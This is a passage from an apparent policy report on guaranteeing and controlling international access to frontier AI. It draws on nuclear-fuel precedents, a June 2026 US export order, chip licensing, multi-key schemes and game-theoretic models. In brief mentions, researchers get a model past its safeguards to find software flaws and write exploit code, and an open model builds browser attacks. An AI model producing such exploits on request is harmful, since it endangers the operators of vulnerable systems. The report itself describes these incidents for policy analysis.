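That difference supports a reasonable argument for generous access. Frontier development keeps getting more expensive, the leaders have most of the chips, and AI helps them more than it helps anyone else. Epoch AI finds strong evidence on three of four measures that frontier progress has sped up since 2023, with models that reason step by step improving two to three times as fast as others. A country that joined two years behind the frontier could therefore use all the access it received and still be further behind when it left.

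Suppose, for example, that the recipient is two years' progress behind the supplier, measured at the old pace. The supplier now moves at twice that pace, and access to its models lets the recipient move at 1.4 times the old pace, an assumption that is probably generous for a small country. The recipient reaches the supplier's present position in about 17 months. By then the supplier has made nearly three more years' progress, measured at the old pace, so the gap has grown by almost half.

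But the argument leaves out the harm that could follow if the recipient reaches the supplier's present position sooner. In the same example, the recipient would have needed two years to get there without help, and access cut that time by seven months. If today's best models can already do serious damage, for instance by breaking into well-defended networks, the recipient gets that ability seven months earlier, and the supplier's newer models do not remove that danger. They may help defenders, but only if the defenders have them and use them in time.

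The argument is strong if the supplier's aim is to stay ahead, because a country that starts far behind, with a few thousand chips and ordinary access to models, is very unlikely to overtake anyone. The argument is much weaker if the aim is to stop a particular ability from spreading, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling while the recipient accumulates skills and hardware.

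It also assumes that the frontier keeps moving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Under a halt like the one they propose, the frontier would stand still, so each improvement a recipient made would bring it closer, and it could keep using existing models for the research.

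## Can access be both controlled and guaranteed?

A supplier takes little risk in providing access to AI that it can withdraw if the recipient breaks its promise. But a tax office that runs on a foreign company's model needs to know that nobody will cut it off for other reasons, such as a trade dispute or a new president's dislike of the deal. A promise of access is less valuable to the recipient when the access is easier to withdraw. If the supplier hands over model weights or chips instead, the recipient can rely on them, but the supplier can't get them back.

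Nuclear suppliers have faced a conflict between controlling access and guaranteeing it since the 1970s. The same conflict arose in AI in June 2026, when a US government order left the whole world without Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks.

### Fuel that a supplier can withhold

Russia's deal to fuel Iran's Bushehr power reactor gives Russia about as much control as a supplier of reactor fuel can have. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia delivers the enriched fuel, and Iran must return it once it is spent and cool enough to transport. Iran gets electricity without needing an enrichment plant for the reactor, but it gives up the plutonium that forms in the fuel and depends on one supplier. The first fuel arrived in December 2007 after repeated delays, which Russia blamed on late payments. Many observers suspected that Russia was also delaying the fuel to pressure Iran over enrichment.

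A government whose supplier cuts off its reactor fuel has months to negotiate or find another seller, because one load of fuel lasts a year or more and the operator can store the next load on site.

Until the mid-1970s, the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, and it made some signed contracts conditional, though the customers had done nothing wrong. Brazil, one of those customers, no longer trusted American supply, and partly for that reason it signed an agreement with West Germany the following year that included enrichment and reprocessing technology.

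After India's nuclear test in 1974, suppliers also began to change their terms for political reasons. Canada withheld uranium from Western Europe and Japan for most of 1977 while it negotiated stricter safeguards. In 1978, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made IAEA safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of most exports, even under agreements already in force. India refused these safeguards and lost the fuel that the United States had promised in 1963 to supply to the Tarapur power station for thirty years. India had given Congress good reason to worry, but other customers could see that Congress could override an American supply commitment by passing a law. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, which kept the power station running and made the American sanction much less effective.

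In the same act, Congress declared that the United States would be a reliable supplier and instructed the president to seek an international fuel authority, which governments never created.

Iran's favourite example of a broken promise is its deal with Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif and lent more than $1 billion towards the plant it was building. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. They later asked for their share of the uranium, but France refused. A 1991 settlement returned Iran's money but gave it no fuel. Iranian officials have used the episode ever since to argue that only a plant in Iran can guarantee Iran's fuel.

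That argument suits a government that wants to enrich uranium anyway, and Iran had broken its side of the contract first. Still, the French government decided what left the plant because it was in France. Countries that helped pay for a joint AI project with servers in the United States would be in much the same position.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The idea of a guaranteed reserve returned after 2003. Most proposals since then would insure states against losing their fuel for reasons other than proliferation, according to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010). On paper, this resolves much of the conflict, because suppliers can still punish a state that seeks a bomb but can't use its fuel supply as leverage in other disputes.

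The main result is a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride that the IAEA owns and controls, held at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. About two-thirds of that weight is uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor for about three years. Funding began with a $50 million offer from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. Governments had pledged that much by 2009 (Arms Control Association, 2015). The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and it opened in October 2019.

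A state can buy from the bank only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of fuel to a power plant.
- The state cannot get the fuel on the market or from another government.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA's latest annual report found no diversion of its declared material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.

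The buyer pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to restock the bank, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and only has to keep the board informed, according to the IAEA. The Director General also decides on requests to a similar Russian reserve at Angarsk, according to NTI. An unfriendly government therefore can't just get a sale voted down, but it could try to bring a safeguards complaint before the board.

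An earlier draft of the rules required safeguards only on the fuel the bank supplied, which would have made countries outside the NPT eligible (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The final rules exclude those countries. They also exclude some of the customers most worried about being cut off, such as Iran, whose safeguards record has been under consideration by the board for most of the time since 2003.

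No state has asked for fuel from the bank since it opened, the plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank can still be useful as insurance, and the commercial market has mostly worked. But it has not persuaded Iran, Saudi Arabia or South Korea to drop their interest in enrichment, so it seems to reassure the states that were least worried to begin with.

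Britain proposed a different kind of assurance, in which the supplier state makes the promise itself. According to the IAEA, the supplier would agree not to interrupt enrichment services and could demand nothing beyond its international obligations and its published export standards. Because the standards are published, the supplier could not invent a new condition in the middle of a dispute. Its legislature might still be able to rewrite the standards, as Congress did in 1978.

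### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to export either model to any country or to let any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

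Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

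Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a Times report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations in circulation. One is a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is the company's long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. None of these explanations involves wrongdoing by the British hospitals,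 companies and researchers who lost Fable 5 that evening.

The legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply: a customer can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this a stretch, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals do not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

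An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that other government departments had not reviewed the order, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress no such review was necessary. Anthropic had complied within hours, and the government lifted the order a week after the lawsuit, so the order took effect and ended before any court could decide whether it was lawful. A recipient state that relied on a supplier's courts to protect its access would have to expect the same delay.

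Service came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (letter quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

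Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it refuses more harmless coding requests as well. The company promised US agencies early access to its most advanced models, along with computing power to test them. Foreign customers had no part in these negotiations, and nobody promised them that the controls would not return.

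Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A recipient state would want the same process and some notice before losing access. Fable 5's users had no time to adjust, whereas nuclear customers had months when they lost a supplier.

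### Allies and Chinese models

European politicians across the spectrum called the order a "kill switch". In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects these and other reactions. Politicians in Canada and the Netherlands made similar complaints, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The European Commission's spokesperson told reporters, more mildly, that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder.

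On 3 June the Commission had already proposed Europe's main programme for reducing its dependence, a package meant to attract about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over ten years. It had not settled how to pay for this, and only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, warned in its note on the suspension, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), that data centres on French soil would not stop Washington from cutting off American services that run in them. The Council wanted France and Europe to do their own frontier research. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and preferred smaller models and alliances.

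AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* observes that European governments had not yet built the leading American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. The damage might have been worse if they had, and a guaranteed-access agreement would encourage recipients to integrate the models this deeply.

Before the order, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos. Sung Kim, the founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI instead (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But later that month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so changing companies does not help much if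 both are subject to the same government.

Use of Chinese models rose sharply in June. OpenRouter, an American service that lets more than eight million users switch between AI models, recorded 25 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the last week of the month. That was more than double the late May figure and 78 percent above the American total, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The order probably contributed to the rise, but price did too. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February. A million tokens of output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, by Gordon's figures, while Fable 5 charged $50. Coinbase switched much of its work to save money, and a founder of the delivery company DoorDash described a Chinese model as better and cheaper, according to Fortune (2026).

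OpenRouter's users are also mostly engineers, who can change models in an afternoon and change back just as easily. A government choosing models to run its public services moves more slowly, and nobody has shown that any government has switched to Chinese models because of the order. Froman says such governments now face a choice between American models they could lose at any time and alternatives, largely Chinese, that are a step behind and carry their own risks. A country that downloads Chinese weights can keep them, but it has no assurance that Chinese companies will keep publishing new ones.

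### Vetted users on the supplier's servers

Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict their most dangerous models to approved users, and they can drop one customer without cutting off the others. In June, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it didn't know which users were foreign. An agreement that named the hospitals, ministries and security teams entitled to access would avoid that problem. The exemption of 26 June worked this way and let foreign employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. But those organisations were American, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for partners abroad.

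Vetting therefore makes it possible to cut off fewer people, but the recipient still has to trust both the company and its government. A supplier state could strengthen its promise of access by adapting the British fuel assurance. The state would publish the permitted grounds for suspension, give notice except in an emergency, and exempt approved institutions from general orders like the one in June. The promise would be worth more if the state's parliament wrote it into law, though a later parliament could repeal it.

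### Chips that need permission to run

Gomes proposes controlling chips instead of models. Countries could download open weights and adapt them freely, but new AI chips would carry hardware that records or limits what they do. Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored systems. In one example of the demand, American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

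The most ambitious version is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). It would put a security processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could attest to how the chip had been used by issuing a signed statement that outsiders can check. The statement might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP without revealing the data or the weights. The processor could also enforce rules that the parties to an agreement could update later.

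A simpler version uses licences that expire. The chip checks its own licence, so it can work without an internet connection. Its owner periodically gets a new licence over a network or by physical delivery. If the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

The length of the licence determines how much the recipient can rely on the chips and how much computing it can do after breaking the agreement. Suppose a recipient with 10,000 H100s renews its licence and starts a forbidden training run the same day. At 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, a two-day licence would keep it below MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A 30-day licence would allow about 10²⁵, and a one-year licence about 1.3 × 10²⁶. But a supplier that refused to renew a two-day licence could shut down the AI in the recipient's hospitals over a weekend. A one-year licence would give the recipient time to find a replacement, but also enough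 compute to train a model well beyond DeepSeek-R1.

Chips that could run AI models but not train large ones would ease this trade-off. A security processor might, for instance, let each chip connect at high speed only to a small, fixed group of others. This would slow a large training run much more than everyday use, so the supplier could safely grant longer licences. The limit would have to remain effective against new training methods that need less communication between chips.

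Gomes suggests starting with modest rules. Chips would record every training run above a set size, frontier models could run only on registered machines, and owners would regularly have to prove their compliance. An owner who missed a check would first face limits on what the chips could do, and later a shutdown. These rules would detect breaches more reliably than they would prevent them, because Gomes does not want the first version to restrict what anyone may train.

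None of this is ready for a treaty. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and its full protections would need new chips, while unprotected chips would stay in use for years. Researchers have built prototypes of some parts, including a system that prevents secret copying of a protected program. But the protected areas in today's computers are mostly in general-purpose processors, which are too slow for the largest models. In tests that Gomes cites, AI chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as general-purpose processors on average.

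The recipient would also have to trust the chip's designer and whoever issues the licences. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim, made two years before the June order, that a remote off-switch could put off even allied countries.

### More than one key

An off-switch would be more acceptable if no single government controlled it. In a scheme that Gomes borrows from Girish Sastry and colleagues, a chip would obey an instruction only if several parties had signed it cryptographically. The scheme is inspired by nuclear command, in which more than one authorised person must agree before anyone can arm a weapon.

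When chips stop working without a new licence, key holders can cut off service by refusing to sign, so the number of signatures required matters a great deal. If renewal needs k signatures from n key holders, n − k + 1 refusals will block it. With seven key holders, any two could cut the recipient off if renewal required six signatures, but it would take five if renewal required only three. The recipient will want a low number and the supplier a high one, but they can at least negotiate over a figure that both understand.

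The cryptography for this is well established, but the institution is not. Gomes envisions a body similar to the IAEA, with regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) doing the checking. A state that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. It could then lose its certification, and serious cases would go to other governments for action. Every decision would go into a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them.

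Shared keys are much less useful if the machines are in the supplier's territory. The US government did not need a cryptographic key in June, because it could threaten a company under its jurisdiction with criminal penalties. The scheme works better for chips in the recipient's country or a third country, where the supplier cannot order someone to switch them off. But the supplier then has to rely entirely on the hardware to enforce the limits, and the government that physically holds the hardware can take as long as it likes to take it apart.

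### Reserve compute, rival suppliers and escrow

A computing reserve could back up access to AI, as the bank in Kazakhstan is meant to back up the supply of reactor fuel. An international body would own a data centre in a neutral country and provide service to any member whose supplier had cut it off without good cause. Nobody has built one, though Lagodinsky's proposal to pool compute would be a start.

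The cost would not be prohibitive. The country of thirty million people needed about 14,000 H100s for a national service. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen, those would cost about $440 million, nearly three times what donors pledged for the uranium bank. But chips are out of date in a few years, whereas uranium keeps for decades, so the body would have to keep buying new chips. It would probably rent them out in normal times to cover the expense. The chips would also come from the same few companies, so a supplier state could block replacements.

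A reserve works best in a dispute between one supplier and one recipient. The June order affected every country on the same evening, and no affordable reserve could have replaced the lost service for all of them. The reserve's managers would need a rule for rationing capacity, perhaps with hospitals and emergency services first.

Buying from several suppliers requires no new institution, and a recipient can start at once. India's experience at Tarapur suggests that the suppliers should be under different governments. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the Chinese developers make this possible, though their models are usually weaker. Switching takes some preparation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check their data rules, customer commitments and testing requirements before sending work to a substitute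 model. A hospital would have more to check than most.

A supplier's threat to cut off a recipient that breaks its promise is weaker when the recipient can turn to a rival supplier. Suppliers could restore the threat by agreeing in advance to cut off any state that an independent body finds in serious breach, while remaining free to replace one another in all other cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates refusals somewhat like this, but without binding rules. The United States and China would also find it much harder to agree on a finding than the United States and France would.

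Escrow would protect the recipient against permanently losing a particular model. A neutral party would hold an encrypted copy of the weights and release it if the supplier ended access without a permitted reason. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software, in case the company that wrote it goes bankrupt, but it is untried for frontier models. A release could never be undone, and the stored copy would attract thieves. It would therefore be safer for the escrow holder to run the model itself, ideally on the reserve's computers, and give the recipient only the model's answers.

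In its June order, the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 because it feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain it. If the weights had been in escrow, a release clause might have sent that same model abroad. A supplier state would probably also have to approve the deposit in advance, since weights fit the legal definition of an export much better than remote access does.

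The six designs compare as follows:

| Design | How ready it is | What it can prevent | Whom the recipient must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users on the supplier's servers | In use | Theft of weights and much misuse | The company and its government |
| Chips that attest or need licences | Some parts prototyped | Undetected or prolonged forbidden training | The chip designer and the licence issuer |
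| Shared authority to cut off service | Cryptography ready, no institution | A cut-off by one government acting alone | Enough of the key holders |
| Reserve compute | Not built | Loss of service in a dispute with one supplier | The international body and its host country |
| Several suppliers | Available now, with weaker substitutes | Dependence on one government | The suppliers not to refuse together |
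| Weights in escrow | Common for software, untried for frontier models | Permanent loss of a model | The escrow holder and whoever judges the claim |

### Guaranteeing an older model

Suppliers could guarantee access to an older model more safely than to their newest one. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which would have handled many everyday tasks almost as well. An agreement could guarantee such a fallback. The supplier would place a model from the previous generation in escrow, several governments would hold the keys, and an international body would run the model on reserve compute if needed. By the time a model was a generation old, the supplier would know its dangers better, and similar weights might be free to download, so the guarantee would add little to what the recipient could build. The newest models would stay on the supplier's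 servers, where it could withdraw them quickly.

This would serve a tax office or a school system well, because a model that was good enough for their work last year still is. It would help less with defending a country's banks and power stations, because attackers may have the newest models, which can find flaws that an older one may miss. So the guarantee would be weakest in cybersecurity, where the French advisers considered the loss of models like Mythos a serious vulnerability.

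## Would states give up frontier development for access?

The country of thirty million people has a plan for a national model and an offer of guaranteed access if it drops the plan. Its government has to compare what it expects from the agreement with what it could have by refusing. In symbols, it gains by signing if:

pA + (1 − p)R + S > O + max(0, qF − c)

The left side is the value of signing. A is the value of the promised access, and p is the chance that the supplier keeps the promise. R is the value of what the country still has if the supplier cuts it off, such as older models, chips on its own soil and trained engineers. S is any gain in security, perhaps because a hostile neighbour has accepted the same limits.

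The right side is the value of refusing. O is the value of the AI the country can buy or download without signing. The last term is the value of trying to build a frontier model, where q is the chance of success, F is what success would be worth and c is the cost of the attempt. If qF is less than c, a sensible government wouldn't try, so the term is zero.

### Three illustrative states

Suppose full access to the best models is worth 100 to any state. After a cutoff, a state keeps 50. The security gain is 5, a frontier model of one's own is worth 400, and an attempt to build one costs 30. If p is 80 percent, signing is worth (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 50) + 5 = 95. The numbers are only illustrations, and only O and q differ between the states:

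| | No prospect of frontier AI | Middle power | Near-frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI available without signing (O) | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Chance of reaching the frontier alone (q) | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Value of trying, max(0, qF − c) | 0 | 10 | 210 |
| Total value of refusing | 70 | 90 | 300 |
| Value of signing when p = 80% | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| p above which signing pays | 30% | 70% | None |

A state with no prospect of developing frontier AI would sign even if it thought the supplier would probably break its promise of access, because it gives up nothing it could have had. For the same reason, the supplier gets little in return for the access.

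The middle power would sign if it put p at 80 percent but not at 65, and the American order that cut off Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 could easily lower a government's estimate by that much. The estimate of q matters just as much. If officials think the national project has a 15 percent chance of success instead of 10, refusing is worth 110, while signing is worth only 105 even if access is certain. Nobody can measure q that precisely, and the officials who run the project have good reason to overstate it.

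For most countries, q is probably close to zero. All countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, based on figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a government may also want a national model for prestige or independence, which raises F and can make an attempt look worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed.

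No realistic amount of access would persuade the near-frontier state to give up frontier development. Its security gain would have to be about 200, which is possible only if its rivals also stopped. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use threats to encourage a deal that slows AI development in both countries. In the inequality, the threat makes refusing less attractive, while American restraint raises S. Access plays little part, and the result would look more like arms control between equals than Article IV.

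### Why would the leader keep its promise?

p is a fixed number in the inequality, but the supplier decides whether to honour its promise, and may have less reason to once the recipient has stopped competing. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, using a mathematical model of two states. One leads in AI, and the laggard is some number of discoveries behind.

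In each period, both states choose whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it carries a separate chance of causing an accident that hurts both states. A discovery brings an immediate benefit, which is larger if the rival lacks it. Any discovery that moves the frontier might also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a reward in every later period, and the loser incurs a penalty. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

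Without an agreement, the two states usually race, though a laggard that falls too far behind may give up. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the sharing ends for good and they go back to competing. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

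If everyday discoveries are worth little, this deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind, because it will then take what it can get or drop out by itself. But everyday discoveries may be valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep doing research. In that case, a distant laggard is no threat to the leader, which has little reason to share unless it is very worried about accidents, while a laggard close behind would rather try to win. The deal then works only when the laggard is at some middle distance, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

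In their worked example, each period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The deal holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard breaks the deal, and if it is three or more, the leader does. If the payoff for losing is −1 instead, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give something up to avoid it. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. Nobody knows how to convert a gap of two discoveries into months or FLOP, so a real supplier can't use the example to decide which countries to approach.

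Stafford and Trager also consider deals in which the leader pays money instead of sharing technology. The gap then widens, so the leader has less to fear each year and is willing to pay less. A laggard that expects the payments to stop will start racing again before they do. Expecting this, the leader stops paying even earlier, and the deal can fail before it begins. This happens when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. In other cases, payments can sustain a deal when sharing technology can't.

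This is a problem for access through the supplier's servers. Stafford and Trager mention an API as another way to compensate a laggard without giving it the underlying knowledge, but they don't analyse it. A recipient that gets only a model's answers, and uses them for ordinary work, falls further behind in its ability to build one, much as it would if it received money. Its threat to rejoin the race weakens, which gives the supplier less reason to keep the promise. So p depends partly on q, and the states most willing to sign have the least power to punish a supplier that stops delivering.

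Stafford and Trager find the same pattern in the history of the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a ban on spreading weapons, and guaranteed access to civilian technology only after other countries objected, including some that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. Dane Swango, whom they cite, argues that this was not a bargain, because the United States did not consider itself committed to helping everyone who signed and also helped some countries that did not. Later evidence is clearer. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the treaty. It persuaded them because they could not easily get the technology any other way.

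### When sharing backfires

A laggard might accept the leader's technology and continue its own research in secret. It might then reach the breakthrough first, and even if its research failed, the leader's technology would keep it from falling further behind. When Stafford and Trager allow for this, the leader sometimes refuses to share at all. In other cases the deal holds without any inspection of the laggard, because the breakthrough is so distant, or accidents would be so harmful, that secret research isn't worthwhile.

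The leader can cheat too, by hiding its discoveries. To guard against this, the two states can agree that the leader will hand over one older discovery at fixed intervals. But a leader that has made no progress may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or broke its promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a related problem between AI companies that agree to slow down. The longer a company can use a new model internally before rivals see it, the bigger the lead it can build by breaking the agreement, and the more tempted it is to do so. Leading AI companies keep stronger models than the ones they sell, so a recipient would have trouble checking whether it was getting what the agreement promised.

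Sharing can also make a hostile laggard more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a highly adversarial laggard close behind the leader may use the technology before it knows how to do so safely. Help that brings a hostile state closer to the frontier could therefore lead it to neglect safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

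Refusing to share AI also has dangers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result is a reason not to assume that a state left far behind will be careful.

Stafford and Trager's model has a more serious weakness when applied to AI. It assumes that once the leader has tested a technology, the laggard can use it without causing accidents. That is reasonable for a safer reactor design, but an AI system that can break into computer networks remains dangerous however carefully its developer has tested it.

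### What a state can download

O matters to every state in the table, and for general-purpose AI it is already high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with closed models that the public can use. It counts each open model's lag from the first day a closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, so the short lag isn't new. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so the true frontier is further ahead.

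Other measures give somewhat different results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored higher on another index than all but one of the leading closed models when it went on sale in October.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate is based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in the comparison, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. Even so, an open model can do real damage. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet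 reached users. A government that has to defend its networks against such attacks would value a newer closed model much more than a tax office would.

Downloading a model is free, but running it takes chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights, which at half a byte each would fill the memory of about 19 H100 chips. A country without enough chips can rent the model from Moonshot at $10 per million tokens of output. For the country of thirty million people, 20,000 tokens per person per day would cost about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost twice as much. Permission to buy American models at the normal price would therefore be a weak reward, while a subsidy that covered the difference would be worth about $2.2 billion a year.

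A high O makes the recipient harder to satisfy. Let d be the loss from disruption if the supplier cuts the country off, so that R = O − d. For a state with no project of its own, the condition for signing becomes:

p(A − O) + S > (1 − p)d

The country gains only the difference between the promised access and what it could have anyway, and it risks the disruption. For the state with no prospects, the required p rises from 30 to 50 percent if open models are worth 90 instead of 70. For the middle power, a rise in O from 80 to 90 raises the required p from 70 to almost 88 percent.

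This also weakens the safest guarantee a supplier could give, which is lasting access to an older model. A closed model from three months ago is roughly as good as what the country can download today. The guarantee would still save the country the cost of running the model, but it would hardly drop a national project for that.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is trying to build a formal organisation around its open models. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. Fudan University's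 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran and Vietnam were among those that signed on 31 July. Xinhua reported on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). In *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute describes a dedicated fund for training people and building computing infrastructure in developing countries, and says China shares open models without geopolitical conditions. The institute clearly favours the Chinese approach, and WAICO's published aims don't specify how much computing power anyone will get. A separate Chinese government plan, covered in China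 Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), promises developing countries better access to computing power and more training, also in general terms.

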